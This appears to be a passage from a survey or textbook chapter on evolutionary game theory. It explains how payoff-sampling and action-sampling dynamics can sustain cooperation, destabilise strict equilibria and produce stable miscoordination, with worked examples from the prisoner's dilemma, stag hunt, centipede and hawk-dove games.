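Finally, both models assume that people always adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, however small the difference. Ellison and colleagues studied populations in which the probability of switching changes smoothly with payoffs and every strategy in use has some chance of growing. A single mutant can then start a takeover in either direction, as with the noisy learners in Binmore and Samuelson's *Muddling Through*. The long-run outcome depends on how likely each kind of mutant is to spread, and that probability changes only slightly when people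 play many rounds instead of infinitely many, so the two orders of limits no longer conflict.

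## Trying each strategy a few times: payoff sampling

An agent who sees nobody else's payoffs and doesn't understand the game well enough to work out a best reply can still try each strategy a few times and keep the one that did best. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, give the example of a newcomer choosing a route to work. The newcomer drives each road once or several times, then sticks with the one that was best on average. Luck affects the choice, because a baseball game may jam the best road on the day of the trial. Once settled, the newcomer adds to the traffic that later newcomers meet.

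Even in games with only two strategies, this procedure can keep a dominated strategy in use permanently and make strict equilibria unstable.

### The procedure and its dynamic

Under payoff sampling, an agent whose clock rings plays each strategy k times, against a new random opponent each time, and adopts the strategy with the highest average payoff. Let wᵢ(x) be the probability that strategy i comes out best when the population state is x. This probability doesn't depend on what the agent was playing before, so the dynamic is

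dxᵢ/dt = wᵢ(x) − xᵢ.

At a rest point, each strategy's share equals its chance of winning the test. Osborne and Rubinstein called such a state an S(k) equilibrium and studied it without a dynamic. Sethi added the dynamic in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (2000). Later authors call it a best experienced payoff dynamic.

Agents can use payoff sampling without knowing the payoffs in advance, or even knowing that they are playing a game, as Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) point out in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*.

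A strategy grows whenever its chance of winning the test exceeds its current share. A rare strategy can therefore grow while losing most tests, and a strategy that everyone plays has to win every test to keep its share. Average payoffs affect growth only through the chance of winning, and the margin of a win makes no difference. Luck therefore doesn't average out as it does under proportional imitation, where the size of each payoff gap affects the switching rate.

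The hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury of −4 gives a quick example. Suppose agents try each strategy once. The hawk trial beats the dove trial unless it ends in injury, which happens with probability h/2, where h is the share of hawks, so

dh/dt = (1 − h/2) − h.

The population settles at two-thirds hawks. Doves then earn 1/3 on average and hawks earn 0, but hawk still wins two-thirds of the tests.

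Agents also try different strategies against different opponents. Osborne and Rubinstein stress that their agents judge each strategy separately, without considering what the other strategies would have earned against the same opponents. An agent who made that comparison would never adopt a strictly dominated strategy.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, worked out what this means for cooperation. In their game, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l, where g and l are both positive. If a share p of the population cooperates, defecting earns gp + l(1 − p) more on average than cooperating, so defection is always the better strategy.

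With one trial of each strategy, cooperation wins only if the agent meets a cooperator while cooperating and a defector while defecting. The probability of this is p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = p(1 − p) − p = −p².

Cooperation dies out, though slowly. If half the population cooperates at the start, the share of cooperators takes 98 units of time to fall to 1 per cent.

With two trials, the possible totals are as follows.

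| Cooperators met in two trials | Probability | Total when cooperating | Total when defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − p)² | −2l | 0 |
| 1 | 2p(1 − p) | 1 − l | 1 + g |
| 2 | p² | 2 | 2 + 2g |

Suppose g and l are both below 1. Then 1 − l is more than 0 and 2 is more than 1 + g, so cooperation wins exactly when the agent meets more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. One cooperator against none has probability 2p(1 − p)³, and two against fewer than two has probability p²(1 − p²). The dynamic is

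dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)³ + p²(1 − p²) − p.

At 10 per cent cooperation, the first two terms are 0.1458 and 0.0099. Cooperation therefore wins about 15.6 per cent of tests, and its share rises at a rate of 0.056. If g and l are both 0.5, cooperators average −0.35 at this state and defectors average 0.15. The sum of payoff times rate of change over the two strategies is −0.028, so positive correlation fails. Because the game has only two strategies, monotone growth and payoff positivity also fail.

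If both strategies are in use at the start, the share of cooperators settles at about 28 per cent. Cooperators then average −0.08 and defectors 0.42. The advantage of defecting has not shrunk, but 28 per cent of the agents who test both strategies happen to get a higher payoff from cooperating. The population averages 0.28, compared with 0 if everyone defected.

The counting rule holds for any number of trials if g and l are both below 1/(k − 1). Suppose an agent meets j cooperators while cooperating and j′ while defecting. The total from cooperating minus the total from defecting is

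(j − j′) − [(k − j)l + j′g].

If j is larger than j′, the bracket is a sum of at most k − 1 losses and gains, each smaller than 1/(k − 1), so it is less than 1 and the difference is positive. Otherwise, the difference is negative.

The two counts have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger. Cooperation's chance of winning is therefore half the probability that the counts differ, so it is always less than one-half. When cooperators are rare, this chance is about kp, which exceeds p. The share of cooperators must therefore settle between zero and one-half, and Arigapudi and colleagues prove that it settles at a single level between 28 and 50 per cent. That level rises with k, from about 33 per cent with three trials to 41 per cent with ten, provided g and l are small enough.

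The defector's gain, g, has surprisingly little effect on cooperation. With two trials of each strategy and l below 1, raising g above 1 changes the result of only one comparison, in which the player meets two cooperators while cooperating and one while defecting. This lowers cooperation from 28 to 24.5 per cent. Raising g further, even to a million, changes nothing, because defection already won every other comparison in which the player met a cooperator while defecting. Arigapudi and colleagues note that cooperation in laboratory experiments also falls as l rises and doesn't depend on g.

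### When universal defection is stable

Suppose a small share ε of the population cooperates, and agents try each strategy k times, where k is at least 2. Most agents meet only defectors in these trials and choose defection. With probability about kε, an agent meets exactly one cooperator while cooperating and none while defecting. Cooperation then earns the agent a total of 1 − (k − 1)l, and defection earns 0.

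If l is less than 1/(k − 1), that total is positive and cooperation wins. New cooperators appear at the rate kε and existing ones give up cooperating at the rate ε, so their share grows at k − 1 per head. If l is more than 1/(k − 1), one cooperator isn't enough. The agent has to meet at least two, which has a probability of order ε². Cooperators then give up much faster than new ones appear, and cooperation dies out. So universal defection is asymptotically stable exactly when

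l > 1/(k − 1),

leaving aside the case of equality, where the result depends on how agents break ties.

Defection becomes stable again once the number of trials, k, exceeds 1 + 1/l. That takes 4 trials if l is 0.4, 12 if it is 0.1 and 102 if it is 0.01.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 corresponds to g = l = 1. With two trials, this game is on the borderline, and cooperation dies out if agents break ties evenly. It also dies out with one trial or three. Payoff sampling therefore supports cooperation only in prisoner's dilemmas where the loss from cooperating alone is small compared with what two cooperators gain.

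### Which strict equilibria are stable

The same reasoning gives a test for any strict equilibrium. When nearly everyone plays the equilibrium strategy s, only tests with a single surprise matter, meaning one opponent who plays something else. Call that opponent's strategy a. Meeting one such player can make some other strategy b win in two ways:

- The agent meets the a-player while trying b, and this lifts b's total above that of s. Arigapudi and colleagues call this direct support.
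- The agent meets the a-player while trying s, and this drags the total for s below that of b. This is spoiling. It helps only the strategy that does second best against s, because that strategy wins when s falters.

Arigapudi and colleagues prove that, with k ≥ 2 trials of each strategy and barring ties, s loses its stability exactly when there is a group of other strategies in which each gets support from at least one member of the group. If the m strategies in such a group each have a share ε/m, each wins at least about kε/m of the tests, which is more than its share, so they all grow. If no such group exists, some strategy gets no support and can win only after two surprises, so it nearly disappears. Without it, another strategy has no support and nearly disappears too, and so on through every strategy other than s.

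This closed a gap left by Sandholm and colleagues, who had separate conditions for stability and instability. *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2022) gives simple formulas for a broader family of these dynamics.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation supports itself directly. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a rare hare hunter can spoil the results of hunting stag. Suppose nearly everyone hunts stag and an agent tries each strategy three times. If one of the three partners in the stag trials is a hare hunter, stag brings 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 and hare brings 3 × 3 = 9. The all-stag state is therefore unstable with two or three trials, although it is a strict equilibrium and gives everyone the highest payoff in the game. With five trials, stag still brings more than hare after one failure, 16 compared with 15, and the all-stag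 state is stable.

In the game where people earn 1, 2 or 3 for matching on the first, second or third strategy, the state where everyone plays the first is unstable if people try each strategy twice. One match on the third strategy brings a total of 3, while two matches on the first bring a total of 2. With four or more trials of each strategy, all three strict equilibria are stable, as they always are under any monotone dynamic.

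In larger groups, a dominated strategy is more likely to do better in a trial. Suppose each contribution to a public good costs the contributor 1 and gives everyone in the group 0.8. Contributing is strictly dominated because the contributor gets back only 0.8 of the 1 spent. But someone who contributes alongside one other contributor gets 0.6, while people in groups without contributors get nothing. When contributors are rare, a trial in a group of three is twice as likely to include another contributor as a trial in a pair, so even one trial of each strategy makes universal non-contribution unstable.

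In two-player games with one trial, instability requires more support, because a strategy with only one supporter gains only enough players to replace those it loses. Sethi's original condition for this case, as Sandholm and colleagues describe it, is that every other strategy must support at least two strategies.

Osborne and Rubinstein's book exchange meets this condition. Two people each have two books. They value their own books at 1 each and the other person's at 3, and each decides how many to give the other with no promise of anything in return. Giving nothing is strictly dominant. But if 1 per cent of people give one book and 1 per cent give two, each of these strategies wins about 2 per cent of the tests, so both spread. The population can settle with 52 per cent giving nothing, 28 per cent giving one book and 20 per cent giving two. The average payoff is then about 3.4, compared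 with 2 if nobody gives.

### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Stopping ends the game, while continuing lowers that player's payoff by 1, raises the other player's by 3 and passes the turn. With four turns, both players get 0 if the first player stops at once, and 4 if neither ever stops.

Whoever has the last turn gains by stopping, so the other player should stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the first player should stop immediately. In every Nash equilibrium, the first player does so.

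*Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) reports nearly the opposite when two populations use payoff sampling. With one trial of each strategy and at least three turns, populations near the state in which everyone stops at the first opportunity move away from it. At the other rest point, almost everyone continues until the last few turns. The paper proves that this rest point is stable for games of three to six turns and reports the same pattern numerically in games of up to 20.

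| Four turns, one trial | Stop at first turn | Stop at second turn | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 11% | 50% | 38% |
| Second player | 34% | 42% | 24% |

The second player's second turn is the last in the game, so stopping there weakly dominates never stopping. A quarter of second players still never stop, because they happened to meet a cooperative opponent when they tried continuing and less cooperative ones when they tried stopping. Their choice makes continuing more profitable for first players, so more first players continue and second players meet more cooperative opponents.

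These results are for the tie-breaking rule least favourable to cooperation, under which an agent picks the tied strategy that stops soonest. The results were similar under other rules and when agents tested only two strategies at a time.

### Two populations playing hawk-dove

When two populations play hawk-dove against each other, monotone dynamics almost always lead to one population of hawks and one of doves, but payoff sampling can reverse this result.

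With Oprea and colleagues' payoffs, two hawks get 0 each, two doves get 9 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 15 and the dove gets 3. Suppose population 1 is nearly all doves, population 2 is nearly all hawks, and agents try each strategy twice.

An agent in population 1 usually meets two hawks in each pair of trials, so dove yields a total of 6 and hawk yields 0. If one opponent in the hawk trials is a dove, hawk yields 15 and does better. An agent in population 2 usually meets only doves, so hawk yields 30 and dove yields 18. If one opponent in the hawk trials is a hawk, hawk yields only 15 and dove does better. With two hawk trials, the chance of meeting a rare opponent in one of them is about twice that opponent's share of its population. The rare hawks in population 1 and the rare doves in population 2 therefore increase each other's numbers, which makes the equilibrium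 unstable.

Both populations settle at 58 per cent hawks from any start other than the two pure equilibria. Hawks then earn 6.3 and doves 5.5, and a third of all meetings are between two hawks. The average payoff is about 6, compared with 9 at either pure equilibrium, but the two populations earn the same.

With three trials, hawk survives one bad meeting in population 2, by 30 to 27, and the pure equilibria are stable again. The mixed state can remain stable alongside them. To see when, let s be the number of percentage points by which the chance of choosing hawk falls when the other population's hawk share rises by one point. Near the mixed state, the gap between the two hawk shares p₁ and p₂ obeys

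d(p₁ − p₂)/dt = (s − 1)(p₁ − p₂),

so it closes if s is below 1 and widens if s is above 1. The gap widens under monotone dynamics. Small samples make agents respond weakly enough for it to close.

Arigapudi and colleagues calculated s for games in which a hawk that meets a dove gets almost twice what each of two doves would get, and the dove gets almost nothing. In these games, s is 0.69 with two trials, 0.84 with ten and 0.99 with 19. At 20 trials s passes 1, and the mixed state is no longer stable.

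They also ran a numerical survey of other payoffs and of populations whose members use different numbers of trials. In about 40 per cent of cases, payoff sampling led to the symmetric mixed state from all or almost all starts, and in about half it led to the pure equilibria. Because these proportions depend on the cases chosen, they don't show how common either outcome would be in practice. In the newest published work, *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics*, Arigapudi and Heller (2025) also find that populations often converge to states where both strategies remain in use. In a talk on that paper, they list recent applications of the same approach to the traveller's dilemma, trust games and coordination games.

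### Whether larger samples remove the effect

These results depend on agents knowing little, and the usual conclusions return as the number of trials, k, grows without bound. Osborne and Rubinstein proved that if S(k) equilibria approach some state as k grows, that state is a Nash equilibrium. Arigapudi and colleagues showed that every strict equilibrium is stable once the number of trials reaches some threshold. Sandholm and colleagues proved that a strictly dominant strategy takes over from every mixed starting state once k is large enough.

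Before that limit, more trials can have the opposite effect. The table is for a prisoner's dilemma in which g and l are both 0.1, so defecting always earns 0.1 more than cooperating.

| Trials of each strategy | Stable level of cooperation above zero | Universal defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Stable |
| 2 | 28% | Unstable |
| 3 | 33% | Unstable |
| 10 | 41% | Unstable |
| 12 | 23% | Stable |
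| 30 | 22% | Stable |
| 50 | None | Stable |

Agents with ten trials know far more than agents with one and cooperate far more often. At 12 trials, meeting one extra cooperator is no longer enough to make cooperation win, but meeting two extra is. Universal defection is then stable, but cooperation can still persist, because any population that starts with more than about 2.3 per cent cooperators moves to 23 per cent cooperators.

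The same thing happens in the centipede game. With four turns, stopping at the first turn becomes stable at five trials. But in numerical work by Sandholm and colleagues covering up to 100 trials, fewer than one in 10,000 starting states led to that outcome. If just 0.2 per cent of first players changed their behaviour, the population would move away from it. With more trials, the population often cycles instead of settling. The share of first players who continue at their first turn ranges from 50 to 83 per cent with 50 trials, and from 16 to 45 per cent with 200.

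Sampling error explains this persistence. At the rest point with 32 trials, second players who never stop earn 2.00 on average, and those who stop at the last turn earn 2.21. The difference between the two sample averages has a standard deviation of 0.37, so the worse strategy beats the better one in about 28 per cent of tests. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so detecting a gap one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many trials. As more first players stop immediately, the second player's choice matters less, so the payoff gap that agents need to detect shrinks.

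The effect therefore lasts longest where mistakes reduce payoffs least. In the table, a cooperator gives up 0.1 per meeting, but when l is 1, cooperation is gone by the second trial. So the departure from standard theory looks minor for an individual, but it can be large for the population, because many small mistakes add up to the difference between 41 per cent cooperation and none.

Better-informed agents don't always end up better off either. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, both strategies earn 0 against the first strategy, while against the second strategy the first earns 2 and the second earns 1. When agents try each strategy once, 59 per cent play the first strategy and the average payoff is about 0.66. As the number of trials grows, everyone comes to play the first strategy and earns 0.

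Sampling error depends on the population state, unlike the random amounts behind logit choice. When everyone defects, defection earns 0 and cooperation earns −l in every trial, so agents make no mistakes, and universal defection is always a rest point. Under logit, some agents cooperate even then. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) examines a related rule that combines sampling with logit choice. Under that rule, sampling error acts like a random payoff disturbance with a fixed distribution in the large-sample limit, but generally not in a finite sample.

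Agents might stop using the procedure, which is a more serious objection than sample size. The model treats each test as a fresh start, which suits newcomers who choose once and keep their choice. People who reconsider repeatedly and remember earlier tests would in effect be using larger and larger samples. They might also notice others doing better with a different rule. When 28 per cent of the population cooperates and g and l are 0.5, someone who always defects earns 0.42, while the average agent earns 0.28. If more successful rules spread, payoff sampling would decline in the prisoner's dilemma, and so would cooperation. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025) examines whether fully rational players can invade a population of payoff samplers in a modified stag hunt. Coordination games are less unfavourable to samplers, because neither strategy is always the better one.

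## Best replies to a small sample of other people's actions

Agents who use payoff sampling know only what they have earned in the game. People often know more. For example, someone choosing between two messaging apps knows roughly what each would be worth if their contacts used it, and is unsure only how many of their contacts use each one.

Action sampling describes agents of this kind. An agent whose clock rings observes the strategies of k random opponents, assumes that the whole population is divided in the same way as the sample, and adopts the strategy that would then earn the most. The dynamic has the same form as under payoff sampling,

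dxᵢ/dt = wᵢ(x) − xᵢ,

but wᵢ(x) is now the probability that strategy i is the best reply to the sample.

Under action sampling, an agent compares all its strategies against the same k opponents, whereas a payoff sampler tries each strategy against different opponents. A strictly dominated strategy therefore does not look best in any sample, so nobody switches to it and its share falls as e^(−t). In the prisoner's dilemma where payoff sampling with two trials keeps 28 per cent of the population cooperating, action sampling eliminates cooperation.

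A sample of other people's actions can mislead an agent only about what those people are doing, so action sampling can favour a lower-payoff strategy only in games where the best reply depends on what others do.

### A lower-payoff strategy that spreads

Suppose two people who meet get 1 each if both use an old app, 1.5 each if both use a new one, and nothing if their apps differ. If a share x of the population uses the new app, its users earn 1.5x on average and users of the old app earn 1 − x. The new app is therefore the better choice only when more than 40 per cent of people use it.

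Let each agent observe two people. If both use the old app, the agent chooses the old app. If one of them uses the new app, the agent expects 0.75 from the new app and 0.5 from the old one, and chooses the new app. So the agent chooses the old app only after seeing two old users, which happens with probability (1 − x)², and

dx/dt = 1 − (1 − x)² − x = x(1 − x).

When 10 per cent of people use the new app, it earns 0.15 and the old app earns 0.9. But 19 per cent of the agents who reconsider see at least one user of the new app and choose it, so its share rises at the rate 0.09. Because there are only two strategies, this violates monotone growth, payoff positivity and positive correlation.

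On average, the sample matches the new app's true share of users. The bias toward the new app comes from how agents respond to the sample, since they choose the new app unless both of the users they sample have the old one.

The new app's share grows at every x between zero and one. Starting from 1 per cent, it passes 40 per cent after about 4 units of time and 99 per cent after about 9. The average payoff first falls from nearly 1 to 0.6, because people with different apps keep meeting, and then rises to 1.5.

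Universal use of the old app is a strict equilibrium, and every monotone dynamic returns to it after a small disturbance. Under action sampling it is still a rest point, because there are no users of the new app to observe. But it is unstable, because any positive share of users of the new app grows.

### When one equilibrium attracts nearly everything

Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, turned this into a general theorem. A strategy is p-dominant if it is the unique best reply whenever at least a share p of opponents play it. A lower p makes the condition more demanding. Every strict equilibrium strategy is 1-dominant, and a strictly dominant strategy is 0-dominant. The new app is 1/2-dominant because it is the better choice whenever at least half of the opponents use it.

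The simplest case of the theorem is that if everyone samples k opponents, with k at least 2, a 1/k-dominant strategy takes over from every state in which anyone plays it. The proof uses the fact that 1/k is the smallest positive share that a sample of k can show. A single sighting of the strategy is therefore enough to make it the best reply. The probability of at least one sighting is 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ, where x is the strategy's share, so

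dx/dt ≥ (1 − x) − (1 − x)ᵏ,

which is positive whenever x is between zero and one. Nothing in the argument depends on how many other strategies there are, and all the other strict equilibria lose their stability.

The population can settle on the equilibrium with the lower payoff. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, hunting hare is the best reply whenever more than a third of the population hunts hare. Hare is therefore 1/2-dominant, and with samples of two the whole population ends up hunting it and earning 2 instead of 4. When agents instead judge strategies by one round of actual matches, a large population ends up hunting stag. So agents with little information can reach either equilibrium, depending on whether they observe strategies or payoffs.

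Some games have no 1/k-dominant strategy, but the argument still works when applied in stages. Oyama and colleagues illustrate this with a three-strategy game from Young. Each row of the payoff table shows what one strategy earns against each of the three.

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

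All three strategies are strict equilibria, and none is 1/2-dominant. When agents sample two players, they choose strategy 1 only if both play it, because strategy 2 is the best reply to any sample in which strategy 1 appears once. Strategy 1 therefore dies out. An agent who sees one player of strategy 2 and one of strategy 3 expects 6 from strategy 2 and 6.5 from strategy 3, so strategy 3 then takes over. Oyama and colleagues proved that this happens from almost every starting state. The mutation models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Young select strategy 2 in the same game.

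In those mutation models, the population also takes a very long time to leave an equilibrium if it is large and mutations are rare. Under action sampling, the dynamic itself moves the population from one equilibrium to another, in a time that does not grow with the population's size.

### How many people need small samples

It is unlikely that everyone has the same tiny sample. Oyama and colleagues therefore let sample sizes vary and asked how many people need small ones. If λ_ℓ is the share of agents who sample ℓ opponents, a 1/k-dominant strategy still takes over provided that

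Σ λ_ℓ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^ℓ) > 1/k,

where the sum covers sample sizes from 1 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability that a random agent has a small sample and sees the strategy at least once when a share 1/k of the population plays it. If this probability exceeds 1/k, agents with small samples are enough to make the strategy grow at that share. They are also enough at every lower share, because their response is concave in the share and is zero when nobody plays the strategy.

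At shares above 1/k, agents with larger samples help too. The proof of this part uses a k-sided die. In ℓ rolls, at least one face must come up at least ℓ/k times. All faces are equally likely to do so, so each does with probability at least 1/k. Therefore, when a share 1/k of the population plays the strategy, it makes up at least 1/k of a sample of any size with probability at least 1/k. When the strategy's share of the population is above 1/k, this probability exceeds that share.

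The condition holds for a 1/2-dominant strategy if more than two-thirds of agents sample two opponents, even if everyone else knows the population state exactly. It also holds for a 1/4-dominant strategy if 37 per cent of agents sample four opponents, and for a 1/10-dominant strategy if 16 per cent sample ten.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the two apps show what happens near the limit. Let a share θ of agents sample two people, while the rest know the population state. As long as fewer than 40 per cent use the new app, the informed agents all choose the old one, so

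dx/dt = θ(2x − x²) − x.

If θ is below one-half, this is negative and the old app takes over from any start below 40 per cent. If θ is above 62.5 per cent, it is positive all the way to 40 per cent. The informed agents then switch as well, and the new app takes over.

Between these two values, the new app spreads at first and then stops at x = 2 − 1/θ. With θ = 0.55, it stops at 18 per cent. This state is asymptotically stable, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. In it, 30 per cent of meetings are between people with different apps, and the average payoff is 0.72, less than if everyone used the same app, whichever one it was.

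### Why equal samples cannot produce a stable mixture

In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (*American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, November 2025), Arigapudi and colleagues studied miscoordination, in which people who would both gain by matching keep failing to match. They found that it can be stable in two-strategy coordination games when sample sizes differ, but never when everyone in a population has the same sample size of two or more.

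The reason lies in how strongly agents respond to a change in the population. Suppose everyone samples three people in the app game. The new app is then the best reply if at least two of the three use it, so

w(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

This is the same formula as for copying the majority of three people. The only mixed rest point is x = 1/2, where the slope of w is 1.5. If the new app's share rises one percentage point above this level, the probability that an agent chooses it rises by about 1.5 points. The share therefore keeps growing, and after a small fall it likewise keeps shrinking.

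For any sample size of two or more, the curve starts at zero and ends at one, so its average slope is one. The slope has a single peak. If the curve crosses the line w = x at a mixed state, it does so only once, near that peak, where it is steeper than the line. Arigapudi and colleagues proved the same for two populations that respond to each other. Each population's response is a curve of this kind, and composing the two curves still gives at most one mixed rest point, which is unstable.

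When the sample size is one, every agent adopts whatever strategy it sees, so w(x) = x and every state is a rest point.

When some agents have small samples and others have large ones, the combined response can have two peaks with a flatter stretch between them. In the app example with θ = 0.55, the agents who know the population state all choose the old app at the rest point, and a small change in the new app's share doesn't change their choice. The other 55 per cent of agents respond with a slope of 1.64, so the overall slope is 0.9. Because this is below 1, small disturbances shrink.

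Arigapudi and colleagues proved that some mix of sample sizes produces a stable mixed state in every coordination game of this type, unless the two equilibria are equally good. They also extended the main results to some games with more strategies or more players. In a symmetric game, the stable states are the same whether the players come from one population or two.

### Two populations that want different outcomes

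Coordination is also stable in these examples, so a population that starts close enough to an equilibrium stays there. But when two populations prefer different outcomes, action sampling can make both ways of coordinating unstable.

Suppose buyers and sellers can trade only if they go to the same market. A buyer gets 10 from trading at market A and 1 from trading at market B, while a seller gets 0.1 at A and 1 at B. In each population, half the agents observe one member of the other population and half observe nine.

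Almost everyone starts at A, but small shares b of buyers and s of sellers go to B. Almost no sample contains more than one person who went to B.

- A buyer who observes one seller and finds that seller at B goes to B. A buyer who sees one seller in nine at B still goes to A, because the sample total is 80 for A and 1 for B. So buyers choose B with probability ½s.
- A seller goes to B after seeing one buyer there, even in a sample of nine, because the sample total is 0.8 for A and 1 for B. Sellers with nine observations are nine times as likely to see such a buyer, so sellers choose B with probability ½b + ½ × 9b = 5b.

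The shares therefore follow

db/dt = ½s − b,

ds/dt = 5b − s.

A few sellers at B attract half as many buyers, and those buyers attract five times as many sellers. Since ½ × 5 is more than 1, both shares grow and the populations move away from A. The game stays the same if A swaps with B and buyers swap with sellers, so the populations also move away from B.

The general condition has the same form. It multiplies each population's average sample size by the share of single observers in the other population. In the average, a sample counts as zero if it is so large that one surprise wouldn't change the agent's choice, which in this game means 11 or more. If both products exceed 1, the populations end up miscoordinated from every starting point except the two equilibria. If either product is below 1, at least one equilibrium is stable.

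In the example both products are 2.5, and the populations settle with 66 per cent of buyers and 34 per cent of sellers at A. People go to different markets in 55 per cent of meetings. Buyers and sellers both average 2.5. If everyone went to A, buyers would get 10 and sellers 1, and if everyone went to B, these payoffs would be reversed. Under any monotone dynamic, by contrast, almost every starting point leads to one of the two equilibria, as in two-population hawk-dove.

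Giving the better-informed half more information can help or hurt coordination. If they observed two people instead of nine, both equilibria would be stable. When they observe four to ten people, both are unstable. If they knew the other population's behaviour exactly, both equilibria would be stable, but so would a mixed state with two-thirds of buyers and one-third of sellers at A.

At the mixed state, buyers who observe one seller earn 1.6 on average, while buyers who observe nine earn 3.3. The first group earns less because two-thirds of them go to B, where a buyer averages 0.7, compared with 3.4 at A. One would expect them to observe more sellers, or to imitate buyers who do.

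Arigapudi and colleagues offer two replies. In markets such as housing, first-time buyers and sellers keep arriving, so the share of poorly informed people need not fall. People also tend to trust small samples too much. The first reply is convincing for choices people make once or twice in their lives, but much less so for frequent choices with a payoff gap this large. The gap can be smaller, as in their example of a game where both populations prefer the same outcome. There, agents who sample three people earn only about 8 per cent less than agents who sample a thousand.

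They also suggest that bargaining over used cars may be a real case. Larsen found in 2021 that bargaining failed in about 35 per cent of wholesale car auctions where the highest bid was below the seller's reserve price, and that uncertainty about the other side's preferences explained little of the loss. This fits stable miscoordination but doesn't test whether small samples cause it.

### How the two kinds of sampling differ in hawk-dove

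Payoff sampling doesn't need unequal samples to keep two populations mixed. With Oprea and colleagues' payoffs, two trials of each strategy are enough.

Under action sampling with samples of two, an agent in that game chooses dove only after seeing two hawks, because dove is better only when more than two-thirds of opponents are hawks. The agent therefore chooses hawk with probability 1 − s², where s is the hawk share in the other population. At the mixed rest point, 62 per cent of each population are hawks, and one more percentage point of hawks in one population lowers the probability of choosing hawk in the other by 1.24 points. A gap between the two hawk shares therefore widens until one population is all hawks and the other all doves.

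Arigapudi and colleagues found that the symmetric mixed state is stable under a wider range of conditions with payoff sampling. A payoff sampler compares two samples, and luck in either one can decide the comparison, which can make the sampler's choice less sensitive to a change in the population.

### Unequal noise in logit choice

Differences in how well people judge the situation can have the same effect without any sampling, as in logit choice when the noise level η differs between agents.

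Arigapudi and colleagues calculated how much noise it takes to keep two populations in a stable mix, with at least 10 per cent playing each strategy. In their coordination game, matching on the first strategy pays 2.5 and matching on the second pays 1. If everyone has the same noise level, η, it must be at least 1. At that level, 27 per cent of agents mistakenly choose the first strategy even when all their opponents play the second.

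Much less noise is enough if it differs between agents. If 55 per cent of agents have a noise level of 0.55 and the other 45 per cent have 0.01, a state with 21 per cent on the first strategy is stable. Only 8 per cent of agents would make the obvious mistake. The agents with little noise play the same role as the well-informed agents in the app example, because nearly all of them choose the better strategy and they hardly respond to small changes.

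These numerical results cover only particular games, but they suggest that stable miscoordination depends on some people judging much better than others, not on the particular way they make mistakes.

### Larger samples

For any given game, action sampling approaches the best response dynamic as everyone's sample grows, and every strict equilibrium becomes stable. In the app game, the strict equilibria are all stable once everyone samples three people. But the share at which the new app starts to win approaches its true value of 40 per cent unevenly.

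| People each agent observes | New users needed in the sample | New app takes over from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Any share above zero |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 23% |
| 6 | 3 | 35% |
| 7 | 3 | 26% |
| Everyone | More than 40% | 40% |

The thresholds jump because the number of new-app users in a sample must be a whole number, and requiring two out of three is much more demanding than requiring two out of four. With samples of three, a population in which 45 per cent use the new app moves towards the old one, although the new app earns more. If 30 per cent use the new app, the old one earns more, but with samples of four the population still moves towards the new app.

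The sample size needed to prevent stable miscoordination also depends on the payoffs. Arigapudi and colleagues showed that, however large the smallest sample in the population is, some games still have a stable state in which at least half of all meetings end in miscoordination. In these games the two populations strongly prefer different outcomes, so a single surprising observation can change the best reply even in a large sample, as one buyer in nine did for the sellers.

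Combining sampling with logit choice gives similar results. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* considers agents who observe k opponents and make a logit choice based on what they see. In a coordination game with two strategies, let t be the share of opponents who must play the risk-dominant strategy for it to become the better one. The population has a single rest point at every noise level and always converges to it if and only if t is at most 1/k. As the noise vanishes, that rest point approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the app game t is 0.4, so the result applies with samples of two but not three.

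With larger samples, the errors still don't cancel out. When the new app is the worse choice, the probability of choosing it is a convex function of its share in the sample, so overestimating that share raises the probability more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With 10 per cent new users, a noise level of 0.5 and samples of 20, sampling raises the probability of choosing the new app from 18.2 to about 18.8 per cent. The paper calls this a "variance premium", a payoff bonus for strategies whose estimated payoffs vary more than those of their rivals.

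### Other ways of learning from a sample

Action samplers assume that the whole population acts like their sample, so someone who observes two people and sees both using the new app acts as if everyone used it. In *Statistical Inference in Games*, Salant and Cherry (2020) allowed any method of inference, such as Bayesian updating, that gives a higher estimate of a strategy's share of the population when more of the sample plays it.

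If agents meet in random pairs, payoffs are linear in the population shares, so an agent's choice depends only on its average estimate of those shares. Any estimation method whose average estimate equals the share in the sample therefore leads to the same choices as taking the sample at face value, and all the results above still hold.

Other methods of inference can change the outcome. Suppose buyers and sellers start by treating every possible share as equally likely and update by Bayes' rule. A buyer who sees one seller at B then estimates that a third of sellers go to A. A is the better choice if more than one in eleven do, so buyers with one observation always go to A. Sellers with one observation always go to B for the same reason. Coordination on one market is therefore not a rest point if single observers infer in this more cautious way.

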